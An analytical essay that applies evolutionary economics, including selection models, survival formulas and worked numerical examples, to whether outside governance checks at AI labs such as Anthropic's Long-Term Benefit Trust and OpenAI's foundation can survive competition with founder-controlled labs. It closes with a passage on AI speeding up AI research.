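# Selection among organizational forms and the survival of checked governance at AI labs

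## Checked and founder-controlled AI labs, and the question of survival

Selection among organizational forms is the idea in economics that competition determines which ways of running a firm last. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profitable firms survive whether or not anyone in them planned well, and in 1983 Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen asked why particular forms of organization survive in particular lines of work. The idea now applies to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given an outside body power over the people who run them. Anthropic's is a trust, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind have no comparable body. Competition may remove this power if it loses a lab money or slows it down, but the power may last if it attracts staff, customers or governments who value it.

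An organizational form is the set of rules that determine who makes decisions in a firm, who can overrule those decisions, and who receives the profit. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors and receive the profit, and the board chooses and oversees the chief executive. AI labs have departed from that pattern in two opposite directions, checked governance and founder control. Under checked governance, people who are neither the founders nor answerable to them can block, replace or overrule those who run the lab. Under founder control, the founders hold enough votes or board seats that nobody can overrule or remove them.

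Suppose a lab has finished a model that its chief executive wants to release next week, ahead of a rival. Some of the lab's testers believe the model could help an amateur attack a power grid, and they want to delay the release by two months. Under founder control, the executive decides whether to listen to them, whereas under checked governance someone else can order the delay and dismiss an executive who ignores the order.

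Founder control is the more familiar arrangement. It usually rests on dual-class stock, which gives some shares more votes than others, so founders can sell much of the company and still outvote the buyers. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of all US listings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

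Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This status mostly gives directors more discretion. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Its directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner, because it so far exceeded their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other things. But the status alone does not amount to checked governance, because Delaware law, which governs both labs, lets shareholders sue over the balance only if they hold a minimum stake, and a founder with enough votes can run a public benefit corporation as freely as any other company.

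### Anthropic: a trust beside a founders' share

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that carry voting rights but no claim on profits. The single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The single Class F share belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

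According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the general vote fills three. The founders' share outvotes all the public shares combined, so the founders in effect fill those three. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders decide how the share votes. If they cannot form a majority, it follows the split among public shareholders. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. Outside investors therefore have little formal means of checking anyone at Anthropic.

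The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health AccessInitiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg, The Information) puts their pay at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, with no shares. One weakness in their independence is that the founders helped select the first trustees. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, says this could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the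 trustees' independence.

The trust's power is indirect. Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the filing as reported in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can advise and choose directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports that they also have a right to advance notice of certain major actions by the board. To stop the release in the example above, the trustees would have to persuade their directors or replace them, and the board would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. That could take longer than a week. Stokel-Walker reads the prospectus as leaving unclear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

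Even the board majority has been less secure than the charter suggests. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. A month later Jay Kreps, who held another trust seat, resigned. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found the seat still empty on October 7, so the trust had lacked the majority it was entitled to for more than four months. The board was split between three trust appointees and three directors elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

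Who can amend or end the trust matters as much as what it can do. To protect investors, the 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rose over time. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch" for removing mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put a firm's mission above its profit. The switch was not in the company's charter. loops found that the pre-listing charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed, and inferred that any power to dissolve the trust lay in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished.

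The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Under the prospectus, employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, outside investors can no longer remove the trust on their own, and the founders need their employees' agreement to do so. The trust's protection against the founders then depends on whether employees are willing to refuse them.

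The trust has the advantage over time because its share does not expire, whereas the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still at the company. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over after enough of them leave, but also thinks the trustees look more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body.

Anthropic fits neither definition fully. A board with a majority of trust appointees could dismiss Dario Amodei, whereas no board could dismiss a founder with full control. Yet the founders decide every general shareholder vote, and Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors.

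### OpenAI: a foundation over a company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025, after negotiating terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it moved its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation's equity. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation also appoints and can remove every director of the corporation, so it would keep control even if new share issues diluted its stake.

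The memorandum also names a body with power over individual releases, which Anthropic does not have. Ordinarily, an internal advisory group assesses a new model's risks, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It can also require changes to safety procedures.

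The directors' duties also differ. Anthropic's directors must balance profit against purpose in all their decisions. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first in safety and security decisions, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the change. The coalition still thought the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the original proposal. By September 2026 it was more guarded, writing that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

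One reason for doubt is that overseers often sit on the board they oversee. The OpenAI Foundation announced that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both its board and the company's. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors in that position would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has been a foundation director since September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

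### Labs without an outside check

Meta is the clearest case of founder control. According to Weinberg, Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes with less than 15% of the shares. Meta's board and public shareholders can object to a decision about an AI model, but neither can force him to change it.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes. SpaceX gave Musk supervoting shares, which carry extra votes, before it listed in June 2026. A decision at xAI can therefore go up to SpaceX's management and board, but Musk holds power at each level.

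Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has superiors who can overrule or replace him, unlike Zuckerberg. Those superiors are executives of the parent company, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. No one above DeepMind's leaders has the job of putting a public purpose ahead of Alphabet's business.

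Labs are better compared on two scales than divided into checked and unchecked. The first is who can overrule the leaders, and the second is who can remove the overseers. The second matters because a veto does little to restrain leaders who can dismiss the person holding it.

| Lab | Who can overrule the leaders | Who can remove the overseers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's board; on model releases, its safety committee | The foundation's board, which fills its own seats under the eye of two attorneys general |
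| Anthropic | The company's board, where the trust fills four of seven seats | The trustees, who choose the four directors and one another; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Google DeepMind | Executives of Google and Alphabet | Alphabet's board, and behind it Page and Brin |
| xAI | SpaceX's management and board, under Musk | Musk |
| Meta | Nobody, against Zuckerberg's vote | Zuckerberg |

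On paper, OpenAI has the stronger check on both scales. That ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because most of OpenAI's overseers help run the business they are supposed to restrain, while Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they oversee.

### Three meanings of survival

Whether checked governance can survive competition depends on what counts as survival. It could mean only that the company keeps raising money, selling products and training models. It could also mean that the company keeps its legal form, so the trust or foundation still exists and has its powers in the charter. Or it could mean that the constraint still works, so the overseers can stop something the leaders want to do.

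A lab, its legal form and the constraint on its leaders can survive or fail separately, as happened at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The company survived and grew enormously, and the nonprofit kept its legal control. But the board had used its greatest power and its decision had not held, so it is hard to say the constraint was binding. The 2025 restructuring changed the legal form, but the new terms gave the safety committee an explicit power to halt a release, so a change of form does not necessarily remove the constraint.

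Market selection is the process by which firms that earn and raise more money grow while others shrink or close. It acts most directly on the company, but it can also affect the company's organizational form and the constraints on it through conversion, in which a surviving company drops or weakens its checks. Counting bankruptcies would miss conversions entirely, and counting trusts and foundations would miss cases where the overseers had stopped overseeing.

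The constraint is also the hardest of the three to observe. Companies need not publish much about how their boards behave, as Aprill remarked of OpenAI. If a board has gone a long time without a veto, the overseers may be too weak to refuse anything, or the leaders may expect a refusal and never bring the proposal. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, speaking to ABC News about Anthropic, said the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The most convincing evidence would be a case in which overseers forced a decision that cost a lab a lot of money, against its leaders' wishes, and kept their seats afterward.

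## How competition selects among firms

In the 1940s the economist Richard Lester disputed that managers set prices and hire workers by the calculations in economics textbooks, and Fritz Machlup defended the idea. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) traces how another economist, Armen Alchian, came to regard both positions as irrelevant, because economists could predict which kinds of firm would last even if firms did not calculate correctly. By the same reasoning, competition could remove checked governance from AI labs even if nobody at those labs intended to remove it.

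### Alchian's argument

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from the premise that managers cannot foresee the future and that many of their problems have too many variables for anyone to solve. Each choice therefore has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit than another but a wider spread of gains and losses, nobody can say in advance which of them "maximizes profit". Founders who give an outside body the power to delay releases face the same uncertainty. They have to sign the charter without knowing whether a delay might lose them a market or spare them a disaster.

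In Alchian's account, firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, regardless of the reasoning behind their decisions. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road would still be moving. An observer might call them farsighted, although they were just lucky. If the stations moved to another road, different travelers would get through, and the pattern of traffic would change without any driver changing course.

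Selection also depends on relative performance, so a firm needs to do better than its actual competitors, not the best conceivable firm. As Alchian put it, the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Checked governance can therefore survive without being the best way to run an AI lab. A lab whose trust wastes two months of its time can still survive if its rival wastes three on a project that the rival's founder likes and nobody can stop.

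Alchian then added purposeful behavior to his account. Managers who cannot work out the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Copying spares them decisions they might be blamed for, and it explains conventions such as standard markups and accepted accounting ratios. It also produces new practices, because a firm that copies imperfectly may find something better than the original.

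Managers also experiment, but Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best policy. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the mound. The firm must also be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, but in a changing market it has nothing to compare the result with. A lab that adopts a trust, for example, cannot observe how it would have done in the same year without one.

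According to Alchian, how common a practice becomes depends on the probability that some firm tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. Labs with checked governance may be rare because few are tried, since few founders volunteer to let other people overrule them. Their rarity alone therefore doesn't show that checks are a handicap.

### The stronger claim, and Winter's objection

Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke went further in 1951. He argued that, in the long run, active competition would leave only firms that had come close to the best possible position, through luck or skill (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). Economists could then predict an industry's behavior as if every firm in it knew how to maximize its profit. Milton Friedman made a similar argument famous in 1953, using it to defend the assumption throughout economics that firms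 maximize profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) rightly calls Alchian's version much milder, since Alchian claimed only that the relatively better firms survive.

If Enke and Friedman are right, any check that reduces an AI lab's profit, even slightly, will eventually disappear. In Alchian's version, such a check can last as long as the lab's rivals have weaknesses of their own.

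Blume and Easley describe two ways losses could drive out a firm that fails to maximize profits. A firm that funds its growth from past profits runs out of money, and one that depends on outside capital fails when investors refuse to supply more. The second process works only if investors judge firms correctly, because investors with mistaken expectations may keep a badly run firm alive or abandon a well-run one.

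Sidney Winter, whose doctoral thesis took up Friedman's claim, built simple models of an industry to see when the claim would hold. He published the results in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled finding that the claim depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

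One condition for selection is that firms stay the same for long enough. If a firm behaved at random, cautious one year and reckless the next, competition could not select for either caution or recklessness.

Winter therefore separated a firm's actions from the lasting rules that produce them, such as those for pricing, investment and research, as Tokumaru explains in *Innovation and Organization*. In Winter's model, firms that make profits reinvest and grow, firms that make losses shrink, and the process stops when every remaining firm breaks even. Some survivors follow rules that do not maximize profit in general but work well enough at the prevailing price. In later models, such as the one in Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, maximizers with market power can even lose to firms that sacrifice profit to hurt them.

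In Winter's terms, a trust's power to replace directors is a rule, and a delayed release is an action. While the trustees agree with management, the lab acts much as it would without them, so its sales do not suffer. A check can therefore remain in a charter for years without facing competitive pressure, then face it in the first year that someone uses the check.

Traits also have to spread by copying. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) describes how routines pass between firms through employees who change jobs, through consultants, and through laws that impose them. Firms probably copy each other less reliably than people do, because much of a routine lies in unwritten habits. A lawyer can reproduce the wording of a trust agreement for another lab, but not the trustees' readiness to refuse a founder. Other labs could therefore copy the legal form of checked governance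 without being constrained by it in practice.

### How fast a disadvantage adds up

Suppose the output of checked labs grows at a yearly rate g_c and that of founder-controlled labs at g_f. Each year multiplies the ratio of checked to founder-controlled output by

(1 + g_c) / (1 + g_f)

In a hypothetical industry, one checked lab and one unchecked lab start with equal output. The checked lab grows by 100% a year and the unchecked lab by 120%, so the ratio of checked to unchecked output is multiplied each year by 2/2.2, or about 0.91. After five years the ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.62, which gives the checked lab about 38% of the industry's output. After ten years it has about 28%.

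The checked lab has also grown about a thousandfold over those ten years. A company can thrive while its share falls, and the arithmetic alone never brings the share to zero. Costs that do not fall with its share are the danger. If the cost of training a competitive model rises in step with the largest lab's budget, a lab with 28% of the output may be unable to afford it.

The speed of selection depends on the ratio of the two firms' growth factors, so a 20-percentage-point gap in growth rates leads to slower selection when both firms are growing fast.

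| Yearly growth, checked lab and rival | Checked share after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 120% | 48% | 38% | 28% |
| 0% and 20% | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| 100% and 300% | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |

The last row shows how quickly selection could work if a check deprived a lab of something large, such as access to most of the available capital. A modest handicap takes much longer to have the same effect. If the checked lab grows 100% a year and the unchecked lab 120%, the ratio between them takes about seven years to halve, and the checked lab takes about 23 years to fall to a tenth of the industry.

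### Selection between labs and change inside them

The calculation so far assumes that the checked lab keeps its checks. In 1970 George Price published an equation for evolution that accounts for both selection among the members of a population and change within each member. *The signs of change in economic evolution* (Andersen and Holm, 2014) applies the equation to populations of firms.

Give each lab a score z for the strictness of its checks, from 0 for full founder control to 1 for a strong outside check. Average the scores across the industry, counting each lab in proportion to its output. Let w be a lab's growth factor divided by the industry's. Then

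change in average strictness = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures whether stricter labs grow faster than the rest, and is negative if they grow more slowly. The other term averages the change in each lab's own strictness, Δz, including any change from conversion, and gives more weight to labs that have grown.

In the invented industry, the checked lab scores 1 and its rival scores 0, so the average starts at 0.50. After a year, the checked lab's output has grown by a factor of 2, its rival's by 2.2, and the industry's by 2.1. The checked lab's relative growth is therefore 2/2.1, or 0.952, and its rival's is 2.2/2.1, or 1.048. The covariance between score and relative growth is −0.024, so the average falls to 0.476.

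Suppose the checked lab also halves its strictness during the year, from 1 to 0.5. The second term is the lab's starting share of industry output (0.5), times 0.952, times −0.5, or −0.238. Average strictness falls to 0.238. Conversion lowered the average ten times as much as selection did, and selection alone would have needed about twelve years to bring it that low.

The factor of ten comes from the numbers chosen, since halving a lab's strictness is a drastic change and the growth gap is modest. But if the checked lab loosened its checks by only 5%, the average would fall by as much as it does from a year of selection through the difference in growth.

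Studies of productivity use the same mathematics and have found broadly similar results. Andersen and Holm report that selection between firms often accounts for a relatively small share of the total change, with much of the rest happening inside firms. They caution that firms may be the wrong unit for measuring selection, and that managers may change their firms in response to competitive pressure. The same caution applies to labs, since a board that gives up a veto for fear of falling behind is responding to competition, even though its decision counts in the equation as a change inside the firm.

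According to *Price's equation made clear*, the second term covers everything except changes in the frequencies of things. It would also include a new law or founders changing their minds, and either could make checks stricter.

The effect of new labs entering has to be counted in a separate term. If a founder-controlled lab entered at the end of the year with a tenth of the two older labs' combined output, average strictness would fall from 0.476 to 0.433. That drop is nearly twice the effect of the year's selection, even though no checked lab would have shrunk or changed its charter.

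The score has to measure how much a lab's checks constrain it in practice. If it measures their legal form instead, the equation will show no change when the checks lapse but stay on paper.

### A population of five

Selection can remove checked governance only if labs differ in their checks and those differences last. The checks must also put the labs that have them at a fairly steady disadvantage, and selection needs time to work. The five labs compared earlier meet these conditions poorly, though an industry with thousands of small firms might meet them.

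The labs do differ, but each differs from the others in many ways at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have outside checks, but they also have their own products, researchers, backers and starting dates. In biology, a harmful trait can "hitchhike" by spreading alongside a useful one, and *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* extends this possibility to firms. If Anthropic outgrew Meta because it had better coding models, a larger share of the industry would come under its trust, whether or not the trust had helped. With only two checked labs, no statistical method can separate the effect of the check from the effects of the labs' other differences.

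It is also doubtful that labs' governance structures last long enough for competition to select among them. OpenAI rewrote its structure in 2025, and Anthropic's changed with its listing in 2026. When structures change every few years, a handicap that takes seven years to halve a lab's relative size has little time to take effect.

The disadvantage of having a check will probably also vary over time. A two-month delay may ruin a lab if a rival is about to release a similar model, but otherwise matter little. After a serious accident, a lab with credible overseers might grow faster than its rivals. If the advantage in the invented industry switched sides every year, the two labs would be equal again after every second year. Firms can also change the conditions they compete under. Tokumaru recounts that Edith Penrose objected to Alchian in 1952 that firms respond to uncertainty by acting on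 their surroundings, and that economists know too little about the chain of reactions to predict which firms will survive. A checked lab might, for example, lobby for a law requiring its rivals to accept similar checks.

Even when a form of governance puts firms at a steady disadvantage, selection against it may be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites models by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition among organizations took a very long time to settle and weaker strategies often survived because they were established early. Labs that entered the industry early could benefit in the same way, whether they are checked or founder-controlled.

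Luck is a further problem because there are so few labs. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. Alchian concluded that one can infer nothing from a firm's long life without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took.

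Borel's players show that luck can produce long-lived survivors when many start, but luck can also overturn a real advantage when few do. *Natural and Economic Selection* (Schwesinger, 2013) notes that although natural selection is otherwise the main force in biological evolution, chance events play an important role in very small populations.

The two invented labs show how large the effect could be. Suppose their underlying growth rates stay at 100% and 120%, but luck multiplies each lab's output every year by a random amount, which falls between 0.74 and 1.35 in about two years out of three. The checked lab would be the larger of the two in about 31% of cases after five years and about 24% after ten. With a hundred equal-sized labs of each kind, luck would largely average out, and the checked group would almost never be ahead after five years.

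In practice, luck may distort selection more than this, because one fortunate discovery can help a lab for years. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens in which luck carries over from year to year and is occasionally extreme. In the model, outstanding performance comes increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

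The outcome of a race between two labs is therefore weak evidence about their governance. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that checks have no effect on growth and that they lower annual growth by 20 percentage points. If the checked lab were ahead after five years, the odds that checks have no effect would rise only from even to about 1.6 to 1. If it were behind, the odds that checks lower growth would rise to about 1.4 to 1.

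## When firms that do not maximize profit outlast those that do

A long enough run of losses from bad luck will close a firm. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found that firms that maximize profit are the least likely to survive such runs. If they are right, a trust or foundation that costs an AI lab some profit will not necessarily put it out of business.

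### Why a profit maximizer runs out of money

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm starts with some capital and earns a random amount in each period. Whoever runs the firm decides how much to pay out. Earnings add to the firm's capital, payouts reduce it, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

The result depends on Dutta and Radner's definition of profit, which is the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest. They do not define it as earnings because the best policy would then be to pay nothing out, which would make the firm last as long as possible but never give investors a return.

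A dollar kept in the firm protects it against future losses. The first few dollars add the most protection, since a firm with almost no capital could fail at any moment. Each further dollar adds less, until another dollar is worth no more inside the firm than paid out to investors. Dutta and Radner call this level of capital b*. A profit maximizer keeps everything it earns while its capital is below b* and pays out everything above it.

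Because the firm's capital never rises above b*, the same run of losses that could ruin it this year could also ruin it in fifty years. The chance of such a run may be tiny in any one year, but it does not shrink as the firm ages, so one eventually happens. Dutta and Radner prove that the firm fails with probability one and that its average lifetime is finite.

Suppose a lab starts with $2 billion and earns $1 billion a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 billion. If investors discount the future at 10% a year, Dutta and Radner's formulas give a ceiling of about $5.7 billion and an average life of about 20 years.

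Now suppose the lab pays investors a fixed $0.5 billion a year and keeps the rest. Its capital grows by $0.5 billion a year on average, and after some good years it may have enough to absorb almost any run of losses. This lab has about a 39% chance of never failing.

### Why investors fund other firms

The second lab outlasts the first but is worth less to investors. At the same discount rate, the first lab's payouts are worth about $5.5 billion when it opens, and the second lab's are worth about $2.7 billion. On that basis, investors might fund only the first kind of lab.

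They would do so if there were enough equally good firms to absorb all their money. Dutta and Radner think this is unrealistic, because firms differ in how productive they can be. Once the best ones have all the capital they want, investors put the rest into weaker firms, and the return on the weakest firm that gets money becomes the return every firm has to match. A more productive firm can match it without maximizing profit. In the invented example, the second lab still returns more than the $2 billion investors put in, so they fund it unless they have a much better use for the money.

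The people who run a productive firm can therefore decide what to do with the surplus. In one of Dutta and Radner's examples, an entrepreneur takes no pay and leaves the money in the firm as a reserve. Investors receive exactly the market return, and the firm gains a chance of surviving forever. If new firms of this kind and new profit maximizers keep entering the market, the firms with reserves that survive accumulate, while the number of profit maximizers stays roughly level because old ones keep failing. Eventually, almost no firms in the market are profit maximizers.

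The argument fails if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then refuse to accept less than the maximum return. It holds if copying takes any time at all. Dutta and Radner also left out the possibility that a buyer might take over a firm that hoards cash. That threat is weak at the labs where founders hold most of the votes.

This result does not favor checked governance in particular. A founder with full control may also care more about the company's survival than about payouts, and AI labs of both kinds are still reinvesting. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that Anthropic plans no dividends. But the result does undermine the claim, which Enke and Friedman made in different forms, that competition must eventually remove any practice that lowers profit. A productive lab can survive with a check that lowers its profit. Whether the check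 also helps the lab survive depends on how it changes the lab's risks.

### Speed against steadiness

Dutta and Radner give a formula for those risks. Suppose a lab starts with capital y and adds m a year on average after payouts, with a yearly variance of s. If m is positive, the chance that the lab ever fails is

exp(−2my/s)

If m is zero or negative, the lab is certain to fail. More capital and faster average growth both make failure less likely, and higher variance makes it more likely.

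Two hypothetical labs each start with capital of 2. One is fast and takes large risks, while the other is slower and steadier.

| Lab | Average yearly gain (m) | Variance (s) | Chance of failing in the first year | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and risky | 1 | 4 | 18% | 37% |
| Slower and steadier | 0.8 | 2 | 6% | 20% |

The steadier lab's average gain could fall to 0.5, half its rival's, before it became as likely to fail as its rival. Its starting capital could instead fall by the same proportion, from 2 to 1.25. If investors disliked its governance and gave it less than 1.25, it would be more likely to fail than its rival. The comparison hardly matters for rich labs, because with starting capital of 10, both labs' chances of ever failing are below 1%.

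For a check to reduce variance, overseers would have to stop mainly the gambles that could harm the lab most, such as a release that might end in a disaster or a computing contract that the lab could not afford if sales fell. They would need to hear about these gambles before the lab committed to them. They would also have to allow most other risks, since a board that blocked everything uncertain would reduce the average gain as well.

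Directors who can refuse Anthropic's next large computing contract probably have more influence over its survival than they would have by delaying a model. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, which would cover losses of that size for more than fifty years. But Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, nearly seven times that cash, and those commitments could ruin it if revenue fell far short of its plans.

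Checks can also raise variance. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can set off a crisis by doing so, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Suppose the steadier lab also has a 5% chance each year of a board crisis that costs it 4, or twice its starting capital. Its chance of ever failing rises from 20% to about 38%, slightly above the risky lab's, so even rare fights over control could cancel the survival advantage it gained from caution. The 38% figure comes from a version of the formula that allows sudden losses, because the simple one assumes that losses build up gradually.

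### Why selection may never settle

The calculations above treat each lab's average gain as fixed, whatever other labs do. Blume and Easley's 2002 model drops that assumption. Its firms grow by reinvesting earnings, as Winter's do, but prices respond as the firms grow. If the industry reaches a steady state, only profit maximizers remain, but it may never reach one, because the profitability of each kind of firm depends on how much capital the other kinds have. The profitability ranking can change as capital moves between firms, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the process.

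Suppose some banks and hospitals pay extra for models from checked labs, but have only a limited amount of work to offer. While checked labs are scarce, they earn a large premium and outgrow their rivals. As they expand, they compete the premium away, and their rivals, which release models sooner, grow faster. The industry might settle into a mix of both kinds of lab. But if labs order computing capacity years in advance, checked labs could keep expanding after the premium had gone, then cut back too far, and the cycle would start again.

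The present race among labs is therefore a poor guide to how checked governance would do in an industry where more or fewer labs had outside checks. Two of the five labs compared earlier have them. If Meta outgrew Anthropic today, the result might still be different if four of the five had outside checks, or if only Anthropic did.

### If a lead feeds on itself

Dutta and Radner's ceiling exists only because they assume decreasing returns, which means that an extra dollar of capital raises a firm's best average earnings by less than the interest on that dollar. Without this assumption, a firm's maximum profit in their model would be either infinite or zero. A profit maximizer might then have no reason to stop reinvesting, and so behave much like a founder who cared only about survival.

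AI labs may have increasing returns, because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Consider the case where overseers have delayed one of two otherwise identical labs by two months. If capabilities double every year, the undelayed lab is 12% ahead. If they double every two months, it is twice as capable, and if they double every month, it is four times as capable. The same delay puts a lab further behind as research gets faster, even before the leader uses its better models to extend the lead.

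The most direct evidence about the speed of research inside a lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on an index combining many benchmarks had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next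 year.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, so the estimate does not show that the company is pulling away from its rivals. If every lab has sped up equally, a two-month lead is still two months long but now represents more progress.

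The acceleration will feed on itself only if better research tools outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. A model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a lab would therefore have to improve its methods two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress through better methods alone. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

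Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter about equally, AI has to multiply researchers' work by the square of the speed-up in methods, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times the work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the multiple now needed at roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a multiple of about twelve.

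If the multiple stayed at ten, progress would slow again as the remaining ideas got harder. For a lead to keep growing, each new model has to raise the multiple by more than the added difficulty takes away. Cotra thinks acceleration could compound very quickly, and METR's failure to find a bottleneck supports that view. But one year of faster progress is a short record for projecting several more.

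In its October prospectus, as Mowshowitz paraphrases it, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In an amendment a week later, described in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic warned that AI might improve its models faster than its staff could develop safeguards for them. It also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

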